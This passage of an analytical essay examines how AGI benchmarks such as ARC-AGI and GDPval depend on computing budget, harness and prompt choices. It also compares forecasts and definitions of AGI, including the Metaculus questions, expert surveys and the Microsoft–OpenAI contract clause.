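The better argument is that a weakness in one ability can limit the others. Fourati points out that limits on a person's working memory also limit their reasoning and learning, and that engineers find the weakest part of a complex system can determine how well the whole system works. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. The forgetful AI they warn about, which gets full marks on everything except long-term memory storage, would score about 38% on Fourati's measure.

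But that example also shows what is wrong with being so strict. A blind adult with full marks on everything except vision would get the same 38%. That is well below the 54% of the imaginary GPT-5, which is worse than her at seven of the other nine abilities. By the minimum rule she would score zero. Nobody would accept either score as a measure of her general intelligence, partly because she has found other ways to do most of what sighted people do. It is reasonable to let strengths make up for weaknesses where they really do so.

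An average lets a model's strengths make up for its weaknesses, and whether that is reasonable depends on the work. If people bring a model many separate requests, it fails only on those that need an ability it lacks, and the average is a fair summary of how often it will help. If one job needs all the abilities at once, the average greatly overstates how useful the model is. For example, a model organising a three-month house renovation has to read the quotes, plan the order of the work and remember what the plumber said in the first week, and being excellent at calculus won't make up for a poor memory.

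## Test conditions: tools, memory, computing budget and model version

The ratings so far have rested on one set of results for each model. But results can depend heavily on how testers choose to run the model. In September 2026 ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same private ARC-AGI-3 games under twelve sets of conditions, and the scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%.

### Computing budget

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on the same 100 non-public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with two computing budgets. The budgets differed mainly in how many samples, or separate attempts, the model produced for each puzzle.

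| | Cheaper run | Expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The expensive run used about 172 times as much computing power as the cheaper one and solved about 12 more puzzles, at a cost of roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The model's costs are rough estimates because the preview had no public price, and ARC Prize has recalculated them twice using the prices of other OpenAI models.

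o3 passed the 85% mark for ARC Prize's grand prize only in its more expensive run, which exceeded the $10,000 spending limit for the public leaderboard. Chollet's 2019 formula for intelligence doesn't settle which score to use, because it divides skill by prior knowledge and practice and leaves out computing power. Someone who wants to know what a machine can do at any price would quote 87.5%. An employer who could pay a person $5 for the same task wouldn't have used o3, because it cost more than that in both runs.

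ARC Prize responded by requiring every result to include its cost. Its current testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000.

Extra computing doesn't always improve a model's results. Patwardhan and colleagues found that o3 and GPT-5 did better on GDPval with more reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. But *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the higher setting didn't improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons across three Claude models and OpenAI's o4-mini.

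### Model version and practice

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. On ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, while the preview scored 75.7% in its cheaper run. On ARC-AGI-2, the released model scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium effort.

OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles, or about 300. It told ARC Prize that it had not directly trained the released model on them, though that model's training data probably included some from the web. The preview handled only text, while the released model also accepted images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. The released model also had less computing power available. Because all of this changed at once, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the 23-point drop came from the lack of direct training on the puzzles.

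Training on the 300 practice puzzles was within the rules, since ARC Prize publishes them for developers to use and tests models on different ones. But the people who took the test had not practiced on them. By Chollet's formula, a solver that needed 300 practice puzzles is less intelligent than one that reached the same score without them.

The released model's score also depended on how ARC Prize treated missing answers. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. If the other 63 count as failures, its score is about 30%. ARC Prize kept both figures off its leaderboard. It had noticed that answers returned early were more often correct, so the 37 were probably the easier puzzles.

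### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games that can take hundreds of moves, so a model's memory between moves matters more than it did in the grid puzzles. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only what it writes in its visible replies, and the software discards the hidden reasoning behind each move. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning and shortens long conversations using the model company's own method.

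| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

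The effort setting changed scores by up to 45 points in the standard harness and 3 points in the Provider Adapter. Maximum effort also cost the least in both, probably because a model that thinks longer wastes fewer moves. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, which is harder to explain.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared this with the 7.8% of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had played in the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, but Astra had not finished the test.

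OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July. Its staff looked at recordings of Sol's games and saw that the model spent a long time on each move and made little progress. The harness showed Sol a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again at every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

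OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the hidden reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which shortens a long conversation by summarising it. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

The change also put Sol ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 5 had just set a record of 30.2%, almost four times Sol's official score. With the new settings, Sol scored 38.3%. The comparison is loose, because 30.2% appears to be a score on the private games, and Sol did better on the public games than on the private ones even in the standard harness. It was also unclear whether Anthropic's software already gave Claude some of the features that OpenAI wanted for Sol.

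Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. He considers a harness unacceptable if it was built to solve the benchmark or contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. He accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness tests every model through the same minimal interface. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way, deciding for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

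### Prompts and software on work tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues improved GPT-5's results on GDPval with a long prompt that told it to convert every document into images, look for text that was cut off or overlapping, and compare the finished files with the request. The share of runs in which the model looked at its own work rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers also had GPT-5 produce four versions of each product and choose the best.

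The new prompt mostly told GPT-5 to use an ability it already had, and it contained no professional knowledge about law or nursing. That suggests the original 39.0% understated what the model could do, but most professionals don't need to be told to look at a report before sending it. Whether to credit GPT-5 with the extra five points depends on whether remembering to check is part of the job.

Leaving context out of the request can also lower the score, as Patwardhan and colleagues found with GPT-5. They ran that experiment on an earlier version of the task set, so the drop can't be subtracted from the published 39.0%. In an office, the amount of context depends on the manager, so a model may do well for one who writes careful briefs and disappoint one who sends a single line.

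GDPval also tested different companies' models under different conditions. It ran Claude through Anthropic's own app to include the app's new feature for creating files, and ran OpenAI's models with web search, a tool for running code, and some preinstalled software. Claude's lead came mostly from formatted files, so it was a lead for Anthropic's product and not necessarily for the underlying model.

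### How much the harness matters

Programming tests provide the most evidence on this, because many teams have run the same model in different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness often affects leading models' scores on long tasks more than the choice of model does. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic software repairs, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a shared harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, than in the shared one. On a smaller set of 50 repairs, GPT-5 scored 46% in a harness built for programming and 12% in a general-purpose one.

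The harness made a large difference in these cases, but more systematic tests have found smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for the same models in three harnesses across 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the harness explained 0.3%. Most of the variation that the analysis could explain came from task difficulty. The harness mainly affected cost, and one model used twice as much text per solved task in one harness as in another. Zhang and colleagues had said that this kind of experiment, which varies models and harnesses separately, could refute their claim.

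*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) likewise found that no harness was consistently best across seven models. It also cites a comparison in which one model's scores varied by up to 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in one harness varied by up to 16.8 points. The twelve models probably differed more in ability than the close rivals that Zhang and colleagues have in mind. If so, a harness could reorder the top few models without moving a weak model near the top.

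The very large gaps seem to come from harnesses that lack something the model needs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* describes a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. ARC Prize's standard harness, a milder case, deletes reasoning that OpenAI trained its models to rely on. The choice among harnesses that work properly probably matters much less. The effect may also shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores on a programming test that, depending on the harness, range from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

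### Bare model or whole system

People who rank models disagree about whether to assess a model by itself or with its notes, search engine and code tools.

The argument for testing a model without a harness is that the harness can contain its designers' intelligence. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a harness that replays human players' moves and scores 100% on every public game. It had also paid researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such gains don't carry over to unfamiliar tasks, so they are poor evidence of progress towards AGI.

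The foundation also expects good general techniques to be built into the models. For example, asking a model to write out its steps began as an outside technique, and OpenAI later built it into o1. Tests of the model alone would therefore reflect a useful technique once it was built in.

One argument for testing the whole system is that nobody uses a model on its own. Some software has to give the model its input and decide what it sees next, and ARC Prize's standard harness makes these choices too. ARC Prize also concedes that a model may use tools behind its maker's interface that outsiders can't see. Employers, and governments worried about misuse, care about what the system can do with the tools it will have in practice.

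People also use notes. An accountant has spreadsheets and last year's files, and using them does not count against her ability. The professionals in GDPval presumably used their normal software, so it would be odd to test the model without any. Comparing people and models is fair if both have similar help.

By that standard, the Provider Adapter seems fairer than the standard harness. The people who played ARC-AGI-3 had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. To match Astra's conditions in the standard harness, ARC Prize would have had to erase their memory after each move and leave them only the notes they had written. The adapter mostly stops the software from deleting the model's own thoughts.

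A defender of the standard harness could argue that memory is one of the abilities being tested, and that a system that relies on its maker's software for memory doesn't fully have that ability. That is a good reason to report both scores, but it doesn't show that the standard harness matches the conditions that people had.

The same standard is a reason not to let Astra write and run programs. ARC Prize allowed this in another harness, PRO-LONG, and Astra wrote its own software for each game. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle fights and predict the guards' patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

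But engineers had given Astra an empty workspace, and it chose and wrote those programs itself, so they are more like a person's notes than like the Duke harness. A reasonable rule would credit a system for any aids it makes for itself and discount help from people who knew the tasks. Testers can enforce the second part by using tasks that the harness's designers have never seen.

Rankings of whole systems are also more reliable than rankings of bare models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 (noise) to 1 (no change). Rankings of models paired with particular harnesses scored at least 0.94 on every benchmark, while rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Testing each model in more harnesses would improve the rankings of bare models more than adding tasks,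 which would barely help because the main benchmarks in the study used only two or three harnesses each.

The choice of test conditions affects which company is ahead now. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, which put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. When GPT-6.2 Astra could keep its reasoning, it scored 100%, which rivals could only tie.

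Two 2025 ratings of GPT-5 tested it with different tools as well as on different tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues switched off external tools for their memory tasks, partly because they think long context windows and search hide a lack of real memory. GPT-5's AGI Score was 57%. It would have been 71% if they had allowed a search engine and a file of notes, and GPT-5 had used these well enough to earn every point for long-term storage and for not making up facts. GDPval gave the same model web search and code tools.

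## When AGI arrives according to each test

The date AGI arrives depends on which of these tests defines it, and ranges from March 2023 to some point in the future.

| If AGI required only this | First model to manage it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Broad success in demonstrations | GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| 85% on ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | December 2024 |
| Parity with professionals on GDPval | GPT-5.2, going by OpenAI's announcements | December 2025 |
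| 85% on ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 |
| 85% on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |
| 100% on the AGI Score | None so far | |

ARC Prize set 85% as the score needed to win its grand prize on ARC-AGI-1. Applying the same threshold to all three versions makes their dates comparable. ARC Prize rejects using its tests to date the arrival of AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

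The GDPval date is the least certain. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had a win-or-tie rate of about 71%, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't name the first model to pass 50%, so another company's model may have done so a few weeks earlier.

Most of these dates would change with a different pass mark or different test conditions. The o3 preview passed only with its larger computing budget, and Astra passed only in the harness that kept its hidden reasoning. In the standard harness, no model had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by early December 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, a pass mark of 80% would have given an earlier date, because OpenAI lists 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out before GPT-5.5.

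### Extending a trend line

The only way to get a date from the AGI Score is to extrapolate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, a gain of 30 points in 29 months. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and a model would reach 100% in early 2029.

Small changes to the inputs move this date by months. With the 58% that Hendrycks and colleagues first published for GPT-5, the line reaches 100% in November 2028. If they had tested GPT-4 with images and it had earned four points for vision, as GPT-5 did, the line would reach 100% in August 2029.

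A bigger problem is that the total hides which abilities improved. The same two models give a separate line for each ability.

| Ability | Points gained from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Points still missing | Full marks at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 4 | 0 | Already reached |
| Mathematics | 6 | 0 | Already reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | August 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | March 2027 |
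| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | January 2028 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | March 2029 |
| Working memory | 2 | 6 | November 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0 | 6 | Never |
| Speed | 0 | 7 | Never |

A third of the 30-point gain came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has the maximum score. The projection to 2029 therefore depends on other abilities improving fast enough to keep the total rising at the same pace. If each ability instead continued to improve at its own past rate, the total would stop at 77% in 2032.

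A forecast of "never" is also unreliable, because the pass marks hide partial progress and an ability that did not improve between two models may improve sharply in the next. A module that lets a model keep learning after its release might earn most of the ten points for memory storage at once. Until then, no model can score above 90%, however much its other abilities improve. The straight-line forecast ignores this limit and passes 90% in April 2028. A date for AGI on this test is therefore mostly a guess about when models will get a lasting memory, which the two earlier memory scores of zero don't help predict.

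Even if we knew when a model would score 100%, we wouldn't know when AI will transform the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation.

### Two lists of tasks on Metaculus

Forecasts based on judgement instead of a trend line also depend on the hardest item in the definition. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who signs up, has two long-running questions about general AI. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for the first "weakly general" system was September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For the first "general" system, the median was November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

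Each question has a list of tasks, and a single system has to do all of them. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that has since ended
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages
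- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms within 100 hours of play

Models that were solving research problems in mathematics by 2026 can handle the exam questions. The forecasting question has stayed open presumably because nobody has put one system through both a strict Turing test and the Atari game. Forecasts for "weakly general" AI therefore depend partly on whether anyone will run those tests.

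The harder question requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine. It must also average 90% on a broad exam of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. The last requirement is to control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. An AI that could do every office job but not this assembly task would not qualify, so someone who thinks AGI doesn't need a body should probably expect it earlier than this median.

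Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus wording, lists three ways to settle the question. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, developers can credibly state that their system would meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. OpenAI's remark that GPT-6 Astra "meaningfully approximates AGI" didn't settle the question because it was none of these.

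The criteria in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) have stayed the same, so a change in definition can't explain the swings in its median forecast, though the people forecasting may have changed. The median was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 by late October 2025, and November 2030 in 2026. Between late October 2025 and 2026, the median for the "weakly general" question moved only from October 2027 to September 2027.

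### Tasks, occupations and professionals

Forecasts can differ widely even when two definitions seem to mean the same thing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first of several surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues have run since 2016. Some of the 352 respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance within 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations.

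An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The gap was almost as wide in the 2023 round, when the answers of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, such as writing a report, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a nurse or a judge does. If so, the researchers were making much the same distinction as the one between scoring well on GDPval and doing the job.

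AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reporting only a median year. It pools the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is harder to quote than a single year, but it doesn't depend on choosing one of the two wordings.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more exact milestone. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes the milestone as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters",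 people with very good records on earlier forecasting questions. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster each thought 80% likely. Someone who held all of the median expert's views would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

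The institute's milestone is much harder to reach than parity on GDPval, which means doing about as well as one experienced professional on self-contained tasks. An AI has to beat the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in a job, including dealing with clients. It has to do this in every occupation the definition covers, so one difficult occupation could delay the date. A forecaster could therefore accept that GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval in 2025 and still expect the milestone in 2050.

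But the demanding definition may not be the only reason for the late date, because the same panel underestimated progress on a much narrower measure. The research group METR estimates the longest software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Panelists expected the longest task at an 80% success rate to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

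The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts milestones inside AI companies instead of AGI. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One of the four reasons was that he now thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

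He also estimated that the length of task models could handle was doubling every four months. If that trend simply continued, cutting the required task length to a third would bring the date forward by about 1.6 doublings, or six months. The group's model is more complicated, but perhaps a third of the shift came from the lower requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

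In November, the group moved up its forecast for a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress.

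Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions, since an AI could replace AI researchers before it outperformed the best tenth of lawyers. But the group also expects AI research to speed up enormously once AI does it, so it would presumably expect AI to outperform those lawyers before 2050. The two sides would still disagree about how AI will develop even if they agreed on a definition.

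### Naming the test, or dropping the word

Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, thinks "AGI" is so ambiguous that any forecast has to refer to a particular definition. He still uses the word, calling GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it does at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. Readers can see which abilities he is counting and which he admits are missing, even if they dislike the label.

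Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), discusses a prediction that doesn't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes predictions for the next 12 months in his annual *State of AI Report* and grades the previous year's. His latest grades were two right, five partly right and three wrong. He counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them are met, but the last prediction in the 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", with no definition and therefore no conditions to check. A reader who accepts the GPT-4 demonstrations as evidence of AGI would mark it four years late, while one who requires a perfect AGI Score might well mark it wrong.

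Forecasters can also predict particular abilities or effects instead of AGI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, shows how informative this can be. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years.

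Todd and most other forecasters were wrong about AI's abilities but right that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A single date for AGI would have combined these two predictions.

Forecasts of abilities can also be much more precise. Metaculus forecasters put the highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 at 96.5%, with the middle half of the forecast between 94.4% and 98.3%. The range is narrow partly because the question closes soon and partly because forecasters know what would count as an answer.

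A precise question may not be the one people care about. A score of 96.5% on coloured grids won't help someone decide whether to train as an accountant. Questions about AI's effects are closer to what people want to know, but they can be vague. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking by 2040 as a technology of the century, like electricity, and a 24% chance of ranking as one of the millennium, like agriculture. The scale avoids defining AGI, but people could argue just as long about whether AI mattered as much as electricity.

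### When a contract depended on AGI

People also use the term AGI in public statements and contracts, where a list of benchmark scores would be awkward. The example with the most money at stake was the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it back to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The companies then needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived, and the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter was not precise enough. A 2023 agreement reportedly used the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits instead.

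In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare that it had built AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. Microsoft (2025) described how AGI would affect the companies' agreement. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's exclusive right to offer that technology to developers, would last until AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI.

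Microsoft's announcement did not identify the panel's members or the test they would apply. A panel can still be a sensible way to apply a vague term, because it can weigh evidence that a fixed list of criteria would leave out. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question similarly depends on whether more than half of its panelists agree that AGI exists. But the answer depends on who is on the panel, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig might have verified AGI in 2023 and Marcus would not have.

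OpenAI and Microsoft never had to establish whether AGI had arrived under their contract. In February 2026 they said the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison took the new wording to mean the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

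Fixed dates are easier to plan around than a disputed definition, and both companies said they wanted more certainty. But the change is only weak evidence that they had given up on defining AGI. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the immediate reason for the new talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach the existing contract.
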